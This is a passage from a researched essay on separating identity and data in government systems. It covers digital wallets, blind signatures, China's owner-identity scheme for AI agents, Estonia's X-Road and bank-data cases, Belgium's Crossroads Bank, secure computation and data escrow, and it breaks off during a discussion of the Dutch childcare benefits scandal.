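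### Proving one fact with a digital wallet

Sector-specific codes suit offices that keep files on people for years. But people often need to prove only one fact, such as being over 18, to a shop that has no reason to keep a file on them. A digital wallet is a phone app for proving such facts. It holds credentials, which are statements about the owner that an issuer, often a government, has signed cryptographically.

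A good wallet should offer selective disclosure, which lets the owner show one fact from a credential and hide the rest, and unlinkability, which means that nobody can tell from the credential that two transactions involved the same person. *A Risk Assessment Framework for Digital Identification Systems*, by Woodruff, Drewry and colleagues at Google (2025), lists both among 22 risk factors drawn from a casebook of 37 real and fictional identification products. The paper adds that systems often fall short of best practices that experts have already set out, both because people are unaware of the practices and because improvements depend on cooperation among many issuers, verifiers and technology companies.

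In the usual method of selective disclosure, the issuer attaches a random number to each fact in the credential, hashes the two together and signs the list of hashes. To prove she is over 18, the owner gives the shop the signed list, the statement "over 18" and its random number. The shop hashes the statement with the number and checks that the result is on the list. The other facts stay hidden. Without the random numbers, the shop could discover her date of birth by hashing every possible date and looking for a match, since a century has only about 36,500 days.

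This does not provide unlinkability, because the signature and the list of hashes are the same every time she uses the credential. Two shops that compare their logs can see that the same customer visited both. If either shop sends its log to the issuer, the issuer can look up the signature and find her name. The fixed signature therefore works as a universal identifier, even though the wallet shows no name or number.

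Issuers can reduce the problem by giving each owner a batch of single-use credentials. The shops then see different signatures and can't match them. But the issuer made all the signatures, and if it kept a list, it could still match them to the owner. To prevent that as well, the wallet has to prove that it holds a valid signature without showing it, which zero-knowledge proofs make possible.

| What the wallet shows | Two shops compare logs | A shop and the issuer compare logs |
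|---|---|---|
| The same signed credential each time | They can match her visits | They can name her |
| A new single-use credential each time | They cannot match her visits | They can name her |
| A zero-knowledge proof | They cannot match her visits | They cannot name her |

The table covers only what the credential reveals. A payment card, a network address or a camera at the till can still identify her.

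The European Union's 2024 regulation on digital identity requires every member state to offer a wallet that supports selective disclosure by late December 2026. The wallet's technical framework must not let issuers, or anyone else, obtain data that could be used to track or link users' activity with the wallet, unless the user explicitly agrees. The framework must also enable techniques that ensure unlinkability wherever a service doesn't need to identify the user.

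The technology doesn't yet deliver all of this. With the deadline weeks away, the framework still relies on two credential formats with fixed signatures. Batches of single-use credentials can stop shops from matching a user's visits, but an issuer that obtains a shop's log can still identify the user, even though the regulation forbids issuers to track people. A certificate used to verify the wallet app can also act as a lasting identifier for the device. In 2025 Google released software for zero-knowledge proofs about existing kinds of credentials, which suggests that adoption is now a bigger obstacle than the mathematics.

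Some researchers consider it unsafe to rely on issuers and shops to keep their logs apart. *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (Mayrhofer, Roland and colleagues, 2025) assumes that issuers and verifiers may share data to track people, and describes this assumption as close to the one behind the European framework. The assumption seems right for a government wallet, since the same state may issue the credential and run the office that checks it.

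Even if no one else can link a person's credentials, an official can ask her to link them herself. In many designs, a person's credentials all contain the same secret master key, so that she can prove they belong together and can't lend one to a friend. Goodell and Aste (2019), in *A Decentralised Digital Identity Architecture*, object that if someone can prove a link, others can force her to reveal it. They want people to be able to hold several identities with no provable connection, much as a library card and a bank card have none today.

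One objection to this separation is that a benefit system has to prevent people from claiming twice. Goodell and Aste accept that credentials sometimes need to be tied firmly to one person, but they argue that this isn't necessary for libraries, public transport or mobile data. Sector-specific identifiers offer a compromise, because an office can make sure that each person has only one code in its sector without knowing that person's codes in other sectors.

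### The Decoupling Principle

Engineers have generalised these ideas into the Decoupling Principle, under which a system should keep who you are separate from what you do. Raghavan and Schneier (2023) apply it to cloud services in *A Bold New Plan for Preserving Online Privacy and Security*. They distinguish organisational decoupling, which divides information among organisations so that none holds all of it, from functional decoupling, which divides it among layers of software.

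For example, an internet provider can normally see which customer looked up which web address. In a system called Oblivious DNS, the browser encrypts the request twice and sends it to a proxy. The proxy can identify the customer, but it can remove only the outer layer of encryption, so it can't read the request. It passes the request on without the customer's address. The next server removes the inner layer and finds the site, but can't identify the customer.

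The principle goes back to the cryptographer David Chaum, who asked in the 1980s how a bank could serve its customers without spying on them. One of his answers was the blind signature, which lets an issuer sign something it can't see. The issuer publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third number, d, secret. They are chosen so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d, modulo n, returns the original number. To get a signature on a token m, the customer picks a random r and sends the issuer m·rᵉ. The issuer raises this to the power d and returns the result, mᵈ·r. She divides by r to get mᵈ, a valid signature on m.

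Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, but the steps can be shown with n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7. Suppose m is 5 and r is 2. The customer sends 5 × 8 = 40, which is 7 modulo 33. The issuer returns 7⁷, which is 28 modulo 33. The customer divides by 2 to get 14, and anyone can check this signature because 14³ is 5 modulo 33. The issuer has seen 7 and 28, while the shop sees 5 and 14. Even if they share these numbers, they can't tell which request produced the token, because for every request the issuer ever signed, some r would connect it to this token. An issuer that uses one key only for adults can therefore certify that a customer is over 18 without being able to recognise the certificate later.

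Raghavan and Schneier also redesign credit reporting. In their version, people hold their own credit records in encrypted online stores, and lenders sign each entry so the owner can't alter it. A loan applicant gives the bank access to these records for that application only. The scoring program runs in a sealed part of a processor, where the credit agency can't see the data. With this design, the agency has no central file for an intruder to steal.

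A welfare system could use part of this approach. A claimant could show a signed statement from her doctor or landlord, and the benefit office wouldn't need access to her medical or housing files. But people choose to show records that help them, so a state looking for undeclared earnings needs wage records that the claimant doesn't control. A custodian has to hold those records, and decoupling can only keep them separate from other files.

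Raghavan and Schneier suggest that a system is properly decoupled if users would feel comfortable dividing it among "a noncolluding group of adversaries". They admit that most of their solutions depend on the parties not colluding, but they think companies have good reason not to collude, since discovery would ruin their reputations. They think secret government orders to companies are a real risk but often an overstated one, because such orders would be hard to hide in an international market.

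This argument is much weaker for the offices of a single government. A tax office that shares data improperly doesn't lose taxpayers to a competitor. A government may also not need to share data secretly, because it can often change the law and order the sharing openly.

### China's identity layer for AI agents

China has built a system that separates the identity of an AI agent's owner from the record of what the agent does. An AI agent is software that acts on somebody's behalf, for instance by booking a trip or signing a contract. The businesses it deals with may want to know that a real person is legally responsible for it. The Chinese system hides the owner's name from every business, although showing it would be simpler, and divides the information needed to find the name between two government bodies.

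One of them is the Ministry of Public Security, which runs a national service for proving identity online. The service's rules, 公安部's *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), took effect on 15 July 2025 and provide for codes of letters and digits that correspond to a person but don't openly contain any identity information. The other is the State Information Center, which belongs to the country's economic planning agency.

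An owner registers an agent in these steps:

1. She opens the State Information Center's app, which sends her to the ministry's service. The service checks her identity, including her face.
2. The ministry returns a reference number to the Center, without her name. The number stays the same whenever she deals with the Center, but any other organisation would get a different one. It is in effect a sector-specific identifier.
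3. She installs the Center's connector software on her own device or cloud server. The agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one.
4. The Center records the public key next to her reference number and issues a credential confirming that a verified person stands behind the agent.
5. The China Internet Network Information Center, which runs the .cn domain, gives the agent an address that looks like an email address.

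When the agent contacts a business that requires accountability, the connector generates a fresh proof from the credential. The business checks the proof and keeps it. If the agent later commits a fraud, investigators take the proof to the State Information Center and get the reference number. They then take that number to the ministry and get the name.

| Holder | What it can see |
|---|---|
| Business | What the agent did there, and the agent's address |
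| State Information Center | The agent and the owner's reference number |
| Ministry of Public Security | The reference number and the owner's name |
| Investigators with both answers | The agent, what it did and the owner's name |

This protects people from companies, thieves and individual officials. A business can't sell a name it never had. The Center stores agents and the ministry stores names, so someone who breaks into only one of them can't match the two. A single database would expose both to an intruder, even if it had strict access rules.

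The protection is less complete for the agents themselves. Each agent has one public address, so businesses can pool their records and build a profile of it. If an agent keeps booking appointments for one household, its owner is easy to guess. The Center can also tell which agents belong to the same person, because they share a reference number. A person cheated by an agent can't find out who owns it without going to the authorities.

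The system's designers admit that its main weakness is that both bodies belong to one state, which can identify any owner if it can compel them both. The law restricts requests to identify owners, but no technical barrier stops an improper one. They also accept that a split cryptographic key would resist abuse better. They chose the weaker arrangement because the ministry's service already worked that way, and a split key would have meant rebuilding it.

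They reply that the system makes identification harder and leaves a record, because investigators have to make separate demands of two bodies, and each can log its own part. Systematic abuse should therefore leave evidence in two places. But neither body notifies the owner, and no oversight body can currently put the two logs together. For now, the only people who read the logs work for the bodies that complied with the demands. The designers call for independent oversight and published statistics on tracing, which would help a great deal. Even monthly totals from both bodies would reveal a sudden rise from fifty traces to fifty thousand.

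The two holders are also less separate than they appear in the diagram. The Ministry of Public Security, which holds the names, directs China's police, the investigators most likely to want a trace. The police therefore need the cooperation of only one outside body, the State Information Center. The ministry also led an earlier identity project, RealDID, in cooperation with a blockchain network run by the Center, according to Biometric Update's *China’s project to verify real-name digital ID leans into national blockchain ambitions*.

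Some of the designers work for the bodies that run the system or have a commercial stake in it. The designers say such a system is defensible only where courts credibly restrain the authority that traces people, but they decline to judge whether China meets this condition. It is hard to see how it could, since the courts, the ministry and the Center all answer to the same party leadership.

They planned a public launch for the third quarter of 2026. By early December there was no public sign of it, although several other Chinese schemes had started. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reported on a national standard in June. By late July the scheme's organisers had issued more than 2,000 identity codes to agents under that standard, according to *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (王 and 夏, 2026). A separate network began a trial in Xiamen on 18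 September, after an earlier one in Beijing, the local paper 厦门日报 reported in *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026).

In October the domain registry that supplies addresses for the split system announced another platform with Alibaba Cloud. According to IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026), the platform combines domain names, certificates from two authorities and a tamper-resistant log of registrations. The reports on these schemes emphasise that people can verify and trace an agent, but none mentions dividing the owner's identity between two bodies. If one of these schemes becomes the norm, the split system may matter mainly as a demonstration.

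### The power to exclude

All of these designs limit who can identify a person, but they do much less to limit who can deny that person access to services. An issuer can refuse someone a credential or revoke it later, and every service that requires the credential will then turn that person away.

In the Chinese system, it takes two bodies to identify an agent's owner, but one body can disable all her agents. The State Information Center can revoke the credentials attached to a reference number without knowing who the owner is, and businesses that check them will reject her agents from the next call on. The Center's procedures require a formal request from an authorised government agency, but it has the technical ability to act without one. The designers have not settled which agencies may make such requests or how an owner can appeal. Registration is voluntary for now, so the harm to an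 owner depends on how many businesses require it.

In Palakodety's design, the coordinator holds the same power. It can't link a person's identifiers, but it publishes a list of blocked registrations alongside the list of valid ones. If it blocks a person, all of her identifiers stop working at the same time, including those she has never used. Mayrhofer and colleagues warn that the operator of a central biometric system such as Aadhaar can prevent individuals from using their identities, which they call a form of personalised censorship. In their architecture, people keep their credentials on a device or service of their choice, so no central operator can block access to all of them, but each credential still depends on its issuer.

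Some power to revoke credentials is necessary because phones get stolen, officials make mistakes, and criminals pay other people to register for them. How an issuer announces a revocation also affects privacy. If a shop has to ask the issuer whether a credential is still valid, the issuer learns where the credential's owner is shopping. The issuer can avoid this by publishing the whole list of revoked credentials so that shops can check it themselves.

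People can also lose access without anyone intending it. If a face check wrongly rejects one applicant in a hundred, a country with ten million applicants turns away 100,000 people, many of whom may well have trouble finding another way in. Woodruff and colleagues discuss refugee camps where people scan their irises to receive food and cash, and note that a simple code might work well enough with less risk. A code is also easier to replace when it fails.

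Revoking the benefit claimant's credential can have the same effect as deciding to stop her payments. Without a valid credential she can't log in to claim, even if the benefit office still considers her entitled. The identity authority has not looked at her earnings and has no formal power over benefits, so she may have no decision to appeal. Separating the layers therefore protects her only if the authority must give notice and reasons before revoking a credential and an independent body can restore it quickly.

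It also helps to have a second way to prove identity. Someone who loses a driving licence today can often use a passport instead, because different offices issue the two. Goodell and Aste warn that tying all of a person's credentials together makes blacklisting easier, since a single entry can then affect her wherever she has to identify herself. The European regulation makes the wallet voluntary and requires public and private services to remain open to people who use other means of identification. That rule protects people only while the other means still work, which requires offices to keep staffing their counters after most people have switched to the app.

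## Separating who holds the records

Sector-specific codes make two files hard to match, but offices often have a lawful reason to ask each other about a particular person. For example, a benefit office may need to know whether a claimant had a job in March, which the wage office has on record. Two offices can keep their files on separate computers and still share almost everything, so separate storage matters less than how much the benefit office learns from each request and which requests the wage office can refuse.

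### Four ways to share records

The wage office could copy its records into a pooled database shared with the benefit office. It could keep the records and let the benefit office's software query them automatically. It could answer only yes or no to an agreed question, such as whether the claimant earned more than €1,000 in March. Or it could release only aggregate results, such as the average wage of all housing claimants in a city.

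| Arrangement | What the benefit office learns | What the wage office can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled database | The whole file on everyone | Only future updates |
| Automatic queries | The record of anyone it asks about | Any office or type of query, and single queries if somebody checks them |
| Yes-or-no answers | One fact about one person | Any question outside the agreed list |
| Aggregate results | Figures about a group | Any figure that would expose one person |

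Automatic queries can recreate the risks of a pooled database, even though the file stays where it is. Estonia, for example, has about 1.4 million residents, so a program that sends fifty queries a second could look up all of them in under eight hours. If it saved the answers, the benefit office would have its own copy of the register. The office could then list everyone who worked for a certain employer, even if the query service accepts only one name at a time. The program would need only a list of identifiers, which the identity layer can supply. The American SAVE system for checking people's citizenship uses this automatic-query design.

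The copy still differs from a pool in two ways. It goes out of date unless the program runs again, and the wage office can see and limit the queries. If the office accepts at most 1,000 queries a day, the same program needs almost four years. But somebody has to set that limit, and the law may not require one. In ERR News' *Data Protection Inspectorate concerned by state agencies' data collection*, the head of Estonia's data protection authority complained that the country had rules for inquiries into specific violations but none for mass requests. He recalled that the first draft of one bill would have let the tax authority see people's health records.

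Yes-or-no answers reveal far less, provided the wage office chooses the question. If the benefit office can choose the threshold, it can ask whether the claimant earned more than €5,000 and, if not, whether they earned more than €2,500. Each answer halves the range, so ten questions are enough to determine any wage below €10,000 to within €10.

Aggregates can leak in a similar way. Suppose a firm's twenty employees earned €61,000 in March, and the nineteen other than the claimant earned €58,200. Neither figure is about one person, but the difference is her wage, €2,800. The wage office therefore has to compare each request with earlier ones, or add random error to its answers. The benefit office also can't use aggregates to decide whether to pay a particular claimant. They suit research and planning, which was what the advocates of the American data center wanted in the 1960s.

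### One query through X-Road

Estonian agencies mostly use automatic queries. The software that carries them, X-Road, went into service in 2001, and Finland and several other countries have since adopted it. It makes the Estonian state a federated system, in which separate systems stay under their own holders and exchange answers under agreed rules. The technical specification from X-Road (2015) describes the path of a query, which for the benefit claimant would look like this:

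1. A caseworker logs in to the benefit office's own system, which checks who she is and whether she may make the query.
2. The system sends the request, including the caseworker's identity, to the office's security server, a gateway between the office and the network.
3. The security server signs the request with the office's key and opens an encrypted connection to the wage office's security server. The two servers identify themselves to each other with certificates.
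4. The wage office's server checks whether the benefit office has permission to use this particular service.
5. The wage office's system looks up the claimant, and its server signs the reply and sends it back.
6. Both servers log the messages and signatures. An outside authority then time-stamps the new log entries in batches, by default once a minute, according to NIIS's *How Is the Time-Stamping Service Used in X-Road*.

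The messages travel directly between the two offices, so no intermediary can read or collect them. The wage office itself decides which organisations may use which services, but it checks only the organisation. It relies on the benefit office to identify the caseworker, and nothing in the exchange proves that she has a case open on this person. In practice, the wage office grants or refuses access to a type of record, and the benefit office decides whose records to request.

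The logs make good evidence. The benefit office can't plausibly deny a request that carries its signature, and if it deletes its log, the wage office still has its own. If time-stamping fails for more than four hours, a server with the default settings stops forwarding messages, so an office can't keep querying for long without a reliable record.

This depends on how the operators set up their servers. According to NIIS's *Message Logging in X-Road 7*, a guide from the institute that develops the software, they can log whole messages, only the headers, or nothing. NIIS's *X-Road Logs Explained* points out that a log of headers has no value as evidence, because the signature covers the whole message and nobody can check it against only part of the message. An operator may still have good reason to omit the contents, since a full log of health queries is itself a collection of health records.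 Several organisations can also share one security server. If the benefit office and the wage office did so, a single administrator could tamper with both copies of the log.

Since 2017, a service called the data tracker has shown Estonians who looked at some of their records, when, and why. State bodies could choose whether to join, and only 22 of more than 300 databases have done so, according to Tähismaa (2026) in *Andmejälgija muutub kõigile riigiasutustele kohustuslikuks*. On 26 November 2026 the government approved and sent to parliament a bill that would make the tracker compulsory, with a final deadline at the end of 2030. People would see each entry for three years, though entries from a criminal investigation would appear only after it ended. The minister responsible, Liisa Pakosta, credits the tracker with helping to identify several cases of misuse and a cyberattack, according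 to Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026).

The bill requires the office that made a query to send the entry to the tracker, because that office knows best why it asked. An office that misuses a record is therefore responsible for telling the victim. An auditor could catch a missing entry by comparing the tracker with the custodian's log, but the victim has no access to that log.

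### Bank statements and an ambulance record

Estonia's enforcement register is another automatic-query system, which state agencies use to send queries and seizure orders to banks. When it replaced an older system on 1 January 2024, every agency with access to the old one automatically got access to the new one, according to Baltic News' *Justice chancellor*. Over the next fourteen months, the agencies sent the banks tens of thousands of queries.

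In July 2025 Ülle Madise, then Chancellor of Justice, found that agencies had obtained bank data without a proper legal basis. The Chancellor is an independent official who reviews whether the state respects the constitution. Via Baltica's *Estonia* reports that the Financial Intelligence Unit, which works on money laundering, had looked at about 2,000 full bank statements, although the law allowed it only basic account information. One bank, LHV, counted 1,289 such cases between January 2020 and July 2025 and demanded €247 million in damages from the unit, according to Baltic News' *LHV demanding damages of €247 million from FIU over banking data access*.

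These counts were possible because the queries had left records. But LHV's count covers five and a half years, so the records did little to stop the practice. Checking the requester's identity wouldn't have helped either, since the unit was a genuine user of the system. Somebody needed to check whether the law allowed the unit to get that type of data, and apparently nobody with the power to stop the queries did so until Madise investigated.

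In ERR News' *Justice chancellor*, Madise argues that supervising the register is not enough, because it doesn't record all the circumstances in which officials request the data or what they do with it. She compares reading a bank statement to surveillance, since a full list of payments reveals a person's habits, beliefs, whereabouts and friends. People may never find out that the unit has read their statements, in which case they can't go to court.

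The ability to cut off access proved more useful than the log. Pakosta suspended the unit's and the tax authority's access in the summer of 2025. As a result, the unit could no longer tell its Finnish counterpart where stolen money had gone, its head said in Daily Baltic's *Money Laundering Data Bureau seeks powers back from parliament* (2026). In October 2026 parliament passed new rules. The unit may request a statement only for a specific proceeding and only if it can't get the information another way. It must document its reasons, and the data protection authority will regularly review the requests. According to Daily Baltic's *Parliament approves rules for financial intelligence unit to regain bank-data access* (2026), the law then went to President Ülle Madise for signature.

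The same month, Pakosta's ministry suspended access to the enforcement register for the police and the Internal Security Service. They had received access on condition that account holders could see their queries in the data tracker from 1 October, and they had missed the deadline, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia suspends police agencies’ access to enforcement register* (2026). Daily Baltic's *Kapo seeks restored access to enforcement register* (2026) reports that the security service's head replied that the law did not require the tracker for security work, and asked to have access restored for that work. It is encouraging that a ministry could refuse the police. But the minister sits in the same cabinet as the minister in charge of the police, so the refusal lasts only as long as the cabinet allows it.

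A custodian can also fail when it receives a single request that it is free to refuse. In September 2025 the Estonian police asked the state's health data centre for an ambulance record while reviewing someone's firearms licence. *Estonia's Patient Privacy Breach* (Teige, 2026) reports that the centre handed over the record and admitted in November 2026 that it had lacked a sufficient legal basis. The police force's own review of its access to sensitive data had missed the case, according to *Watchdog Warns Police Over Patient Records* (Teige, 2026). The data protection authority has since warned the police that officers must establish which law lets them ask for data and whether a narrower request would be enough. For a firearms licence, a yes-or-no answer about a recent drug incident might have been enough.

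### Belgium's Crossroads Bank

Belgium's Crossroads Bank for Social Security, which a 1990 law created, connects the institutions that handle pensions, unemployment benefit, health insurance and other parts of social security. The custodian of a record and the requester don't settle access between themselves. The Bank stores very little of the institutions' data. It mainly keeps a directory of which institutions have a file on which person, what type of data each kind of institution holds, and who may receive what.

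When an institution wants a claimant's employment record, it asks the Crossroads Bank. The Bank's software checks that the institution has permission to receive this type of data and that it has registered a file of its own on the claimant. If both checks succeed, the Bank looks up which custodian has the record, fetches it and passes it on. The Bank can also forward changes automatically, so that an institution learns when one of its claimants starts a new job.

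A separate body, the Information Security Committee, grants the permissions, and parliament appoints its members. An earlier committee attached to the privacy commission did this work until 2018. The committee decides which institution may receive which data for which purpose, and it publishes its decisions. The hub handles more than a billion messages a year, too many for any committee to review one by one, so the committee authorises flows of data rather than individual queries. One decision can cover millions of requests.

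This makes the custodian partly independent of the leadership, because a minister who wants a new link between two files needs the agreement of people the minister didn't appoint. The committee is less independent in practice than on paper, since it relies on legal and technical advice from the Crossroads Bank's own staff. In 2022, however, Belgium's Constitutional Court struck down provisions that let the committee decide on transfers of Covid contact-tracing data, partly because parliament had no control over its decisions. A committee that answers to nobody can resist improper pressure, but it can also approve things that voters would reject. The court's objection is a good reason for parliament to decide the most intrusive links itself and leave the committee to apply the law to the rest.

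The hub also creates risks. Its directory is revealing even without the files, since an entry may show that someone has a file with a disability fund. All the traffic passes through one organisation, which an intruder or a government could target. The institutions also all use one national number, so they lack the protection of codes like Austria's. Austria, however, has no comparable committee to approve each data flow.

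X-Road and the Crossroads Bank prevent some kinds of abuse and only record others:

| Attempted abuse | X-Road | Crossroads Bank |
|---|---|---|
| A caseworker looks up a neighbour | Records it, unless the office's own software stops it | Stops it if the institution has no file on the neighbour, otherwise records it |
| An office asks for a type of record it has no right to | Stops it if the custodian has set the permissions correctly | Stops it unless the committee has approved the flow |
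| An office queries the whole population | Records it, unless the custodian limits the number of queries | Stops queries about people on whom the office has no file |
| An office uses a lawful answer for another purpose | Does neither | Does neither |

An institution registers its own files with the Crossroads Bank, so a dishonest caseworker could open a false file on a neighbour to query her records. The false file leaves a second trace but doesn't stop him. Neither system can control an answer once it arrives, so it matters how much the answer contains.

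### Computing a total without showing the parts

Cryptography can let custodians answer a question while disclosing less than any of them could manage alone. Suppose three offices pay the claimant every week, and the law caps her total. Housing pays €40, disability €25 and family support €10. The offices want to know the total, but none of them wants to tell the others what it pays.

With additive secret sharing, each office splits its figure into three random-looking numbers, called shares, whose sum has the figure as its last two digits. Housing, whose figure is 40, picks 83 and 9 at random, then chooses 48 because 83 + 9 + 48 = 140. It keeps the first share and sends one to each of the other two offices, which do the same with their own figures.

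| Figure | Share to housing | Share to disability | Share to family support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing: 40 | 83 | 9 | 48 |
| Disability: 25 | 17 | 62 | 46 |
| Family support: 10 | 55 | 91 | 64 |
| **Last two digits of the sum** | **55** | **62** | **58** |

Each office adds up the shares it has received and announces only the result. The three results, 55, 62 and 58, add up to 175, and the last two digits give the claimant's total, €75. The housing office received 17 from the disability office, but that number was random and could have come from any payment between €0 and €99. Real systems work the same way with much larger numbers.

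Offices can still learn something about each other's payments from the total. Housing can subtract its own €40 and learn that the other two pay €35 between them. If housing and disability collude, they can subtract €65 and learn that family support pays €10. No encryption can prevent this, because anyone who knows the total and all the other parts can work out the last part. With a hundred offices, two colluders would learn only the sum of the other 98 amounts. The offices could instead run a more complicated protocol that reveals only whether her total is over the cap.

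For bigger jobs, the custodians usually split each record into shares and distribute them among a few servers, which do the calculation. If a record has three shares, someone needs all three to read it, and two reveal nothing about it. The security therefore depends on a non-collusion assumption, that the people who run the servers won't combine what they have. Calculations beyond simple addition can need a stronger version of this assumption, because the servers have to exchange extra messages.

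Estonian researchers used this method on real government data in 2015. To find out whether students who work are less likely to graduate on time, they needed to link ten million tax records with half a million education records. The tax authority could not lawfully hand over its file, so the researchers had both custodians split their data among three servers, which linked the records and computed the statistics without any server holding a student's income in readable form. The data stayed secret only if no two of the three hosts colluded, and two of the hosts were government bodies. The method protected the records well against a curious researcher or a burglar, but very little against the government, which could have ordered the two custodians to hand over the originals.

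### Matching two lists

A benefit office can't use a total to find out which of its claimants have jobs. It could instead use private set intersection, which lets two offices find the people on both their lists without showing each other the rest of those lists.

In one common version, each office turns every identifier on its list into a number with the same public hash, then raises that number to a secret power and keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime. The offices swap the results, and each raises the other's numbers to its own secret power, again keeping only the remainder. A person on both lists ends up with the same number on each, because the order of the two powers doesn't affect the result. For example, if the hashed identifier is 4, the prime is 23, and the secret powers are 3 and 5, applying the power 3 first turns 4 into 18, and the power 5 then turns 18 into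 3. In the other order, 4 becomes 12, then 3. If the wage office returns the benefit office's numbers in their original order, the benefit office can tell which of its claimants matched.

Both offices have to start from the same identifier. If they use sector-specific codes, an identity authority must translate them first, which gives it another chance to refuse.

The output can again reveal more than the wage office intended. If the benefit office puts the entire population on its list, it learns the name of everyone with a job. The wage office receives only scrambled numbers, so it can't see who is on the list, though it would notice millions of entries. In an ordinary X-Road query, the custodian can see whom the requester asked about. Encrypting the list therefore leaves the custodian less able to attest to what was asked. Possible remedies are to limit the length of the list or to have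 an outside body check and sign it beforehand, and cryptographers have worked out how to do the latter.

### The data escrow

Fahey and Castro Fernandez build on methods like these in their proposals for the American government. They start from the objection that keeping records in separate agencies can increase the power of data rather than divide it. When one agency shares data with another today, it usually sends a copy and keeps the original. If a hundred agencies each keep their own records but copy them freely, the government ends up with more stores of the same data and more people who can use them.

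Their alternative is a data escrow, an intermediary that combines data from several custodians, runs an agreed calculation and releases only the agreed result. Many agencies want the federal wage data on new hires, for example, and an escrow could give them answers from it without giving each a copy. The escrow could also match two lists. Immigration and Customs Enforcement may want to know whether particular noncitizens have committed crimes that make them deportable. The escrow would list the matches and release the list on set conditions, without opening the FBI's crime database to the immigration agency or the immigration files to the FBI.

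An escrow would be easier to run than secret sharing and could handle almost any calculation. Officials would also have a single place to negotiate over what to share, and Congress would have a single place to watch. But people would have to trust one intermediary, whereas with secret sharing they have to trust several not to collude. Fahey and Castro Fernandez suggest that the escrow could be run by a new agency or by the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing. The General Services Administration is part of the executive branch, so the president could give orders to the escrow as well as to the agencies exchanging data through it. The design would be much stronger if a statute set the conditions for releasing data and a body outside the executive had to approve any change to the program. Even then, an escrow would limit only how much the immigration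 agency learns, and the agency could start deporting people with just a list of matches.

Castro Fernandez and other computer scientists have developed an escrow system, partly to let companies train machine-learning models on each other's data without exchanging it. The version for the federal government is only a proposal.

### Keeping accounts of data

Fahey and Castro Fernandez's other proposal would give the public something like a budget for data. Money is easy to account for because every dollar is worth the same, but a record's worth depends on what its holder wants to do and which other records the holder can combine it with. A market price would not show how much a record helps a government act. They therefore suggest tracking how officials use data rather than valuing it.

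The tool for this is provenance, a record of where a piece of data came from, who has held, opened or changed it, what it has been combined with, and which programs have used it. An official could point to one cell in a spreadsheet and see its history. An auditor could search provenance records across the whole government and list all the data that agencies had used to train AI systems, or everything the tax authority had obtained from elsewhere. Such searches aren't possible with the data inventories that Congress ordered agencies to compile in 2018, because an inventory lists the data sets an agency has but not what it does with them. By 2022 the agencies had made only limited progress on the inventories.

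Health researchers already use provenance to check that their results are sound, and security staff use it to find intruders. It works reasonably well inside a single database, but following data from one agency's systems to another's is an unsolved engineering problem, and nobody has yet built provenance records to show the public what a government does with its data. Estonia's data tracker, a partial precedent, can show the claimant that the benefit office looked up her wage records in March, but not whether the office then passed them to the police or used them to train a model that flags other people.

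A complete provenance record would show both and let her challenge a decision by tracing it to a wrong wage figure. It would also reveal a great deal about her by listing every office that had ever taken an interest in her. Whoever kept it would hold a directory much like the Crossroads Bank's, so the record would need its own custodian and limits on who could search it.

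## Separating who decides: three welfare systems compared

A custodian can limit what the benefit office learns about a claimant, but can't make the office interpret that information correctly. If the wage office correctly reports that a claimant earned €12,000 last year, the benefit office may still wrongly infer that she had a job in March. Dividing the records therefore doesn't settle who should make the decision and who should check it. Two Dutch welfare systems and an Australian one divided the work of deciding and checking to very different degrees, and all three ended in scandal or in court.

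### The steps of a decision

Somebody has to write a rule, such as "flag anyone whose recorded earnings exceed their declared earnings by €500", and somebody has to run it on the records to get a list of names. Somebody then acts on the list by stopping payments or demanding money back, and if a claimant objects, somebody hears the appeal.

An office that both writes the rule and runs it can adjust the threshold until it flags as many people as the minister promised. Requiring the office to publish the rule before anyone sees the results makes this harder. If a different office acts on the list of flagged people, its officials have a chance to catch mistakes, provided they can see the reasons for each flag and are free to reject it. An office that hears appeals against its own decisions has a motive to uphold them.

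The appeal is also the only step that depends on the claimant. It happens only if she knows about the decision, understands it well enough to object, and has the time. By then the office has usually stopped her payments.

### Deciding and enforcing in software

Engineers divide decisions in a similar way. In many access-control systems, a component called the policy decision point checks each request against the rules and returns "permit" or "deny". Another component, the policy enforcement point, then allows or blocks access to the file or payment system accordingly.

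Suppose a caseworker clicks a button to suspend a claimant's payments. The enforcement component holds the command and sends the decision component the caseworker's role, the claimant's code and the action requested. The decision component looks up anything else the rules require, such as whether the claimant has had fourteen days' notice, and returns its answer. If the answer is "permit", the enforcement component passes the command to the payment system and logs it.

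This is good engineering because when the law changes, a programmer edits the rules in one place instead of in fifty programs, and a caseworker can't skip the notice period. But the enforcement component applies whatever answer it receives, so if one ministry controls both components, it can delete the notice requirement and suspend 100,000 payments the same afternoon.

The division would check the ministry only if another institution ran the enforcement component and set its own conditions. For example, a treasury that makes the payments could refuse to process more than 1,000 suspensions a day without a tribunal's signature. The ministry would then need the agreement of a body that can refuse. This check would fail if the ministry and the treasury had bought the same model from the same supplier and relied on it to decide when to refuse.

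### One administration in the Dutch childcare scandal

The Dutch childcare benefits system placed nearly every function in one agency, the Tax and Customs Administration. Its benefits department paid parents in advance, based on estimates, and settled the account after the year ended. The administration held the income and benefit records, scored applications for risk, stopped payments, demanded money back and collected the debts. It also heard parents' first objections.

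From 2013 a self-learning model scored applications, and officials examined those with high scores without being told why the scores were high. The Dutch data protection authority later found that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and ruled this unlawful and discriminatory. But much of the harm had little to do with the model. In 2014, for example, officials stopped the benefits of about 300 families because the families used a childminding agency in Eindhoven that the administration suspected of fraud.

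The most damaging error was in the repayment rule. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs, and if they couldn't prove that they had paid their full share, the administration reclaimed the whole year's benefit. Suppose childcare cost €12,000, the benefit covered €10,000 and a mother could prove that she had paid €1,500 of the remaining €2,000. She had paid the provider €11,500, or 95.8 percent of the bill. A proportionate rule would have left her with 95.8 percent of the benefit and a debt of €417. Under the administration's rule, she owed €10,000.

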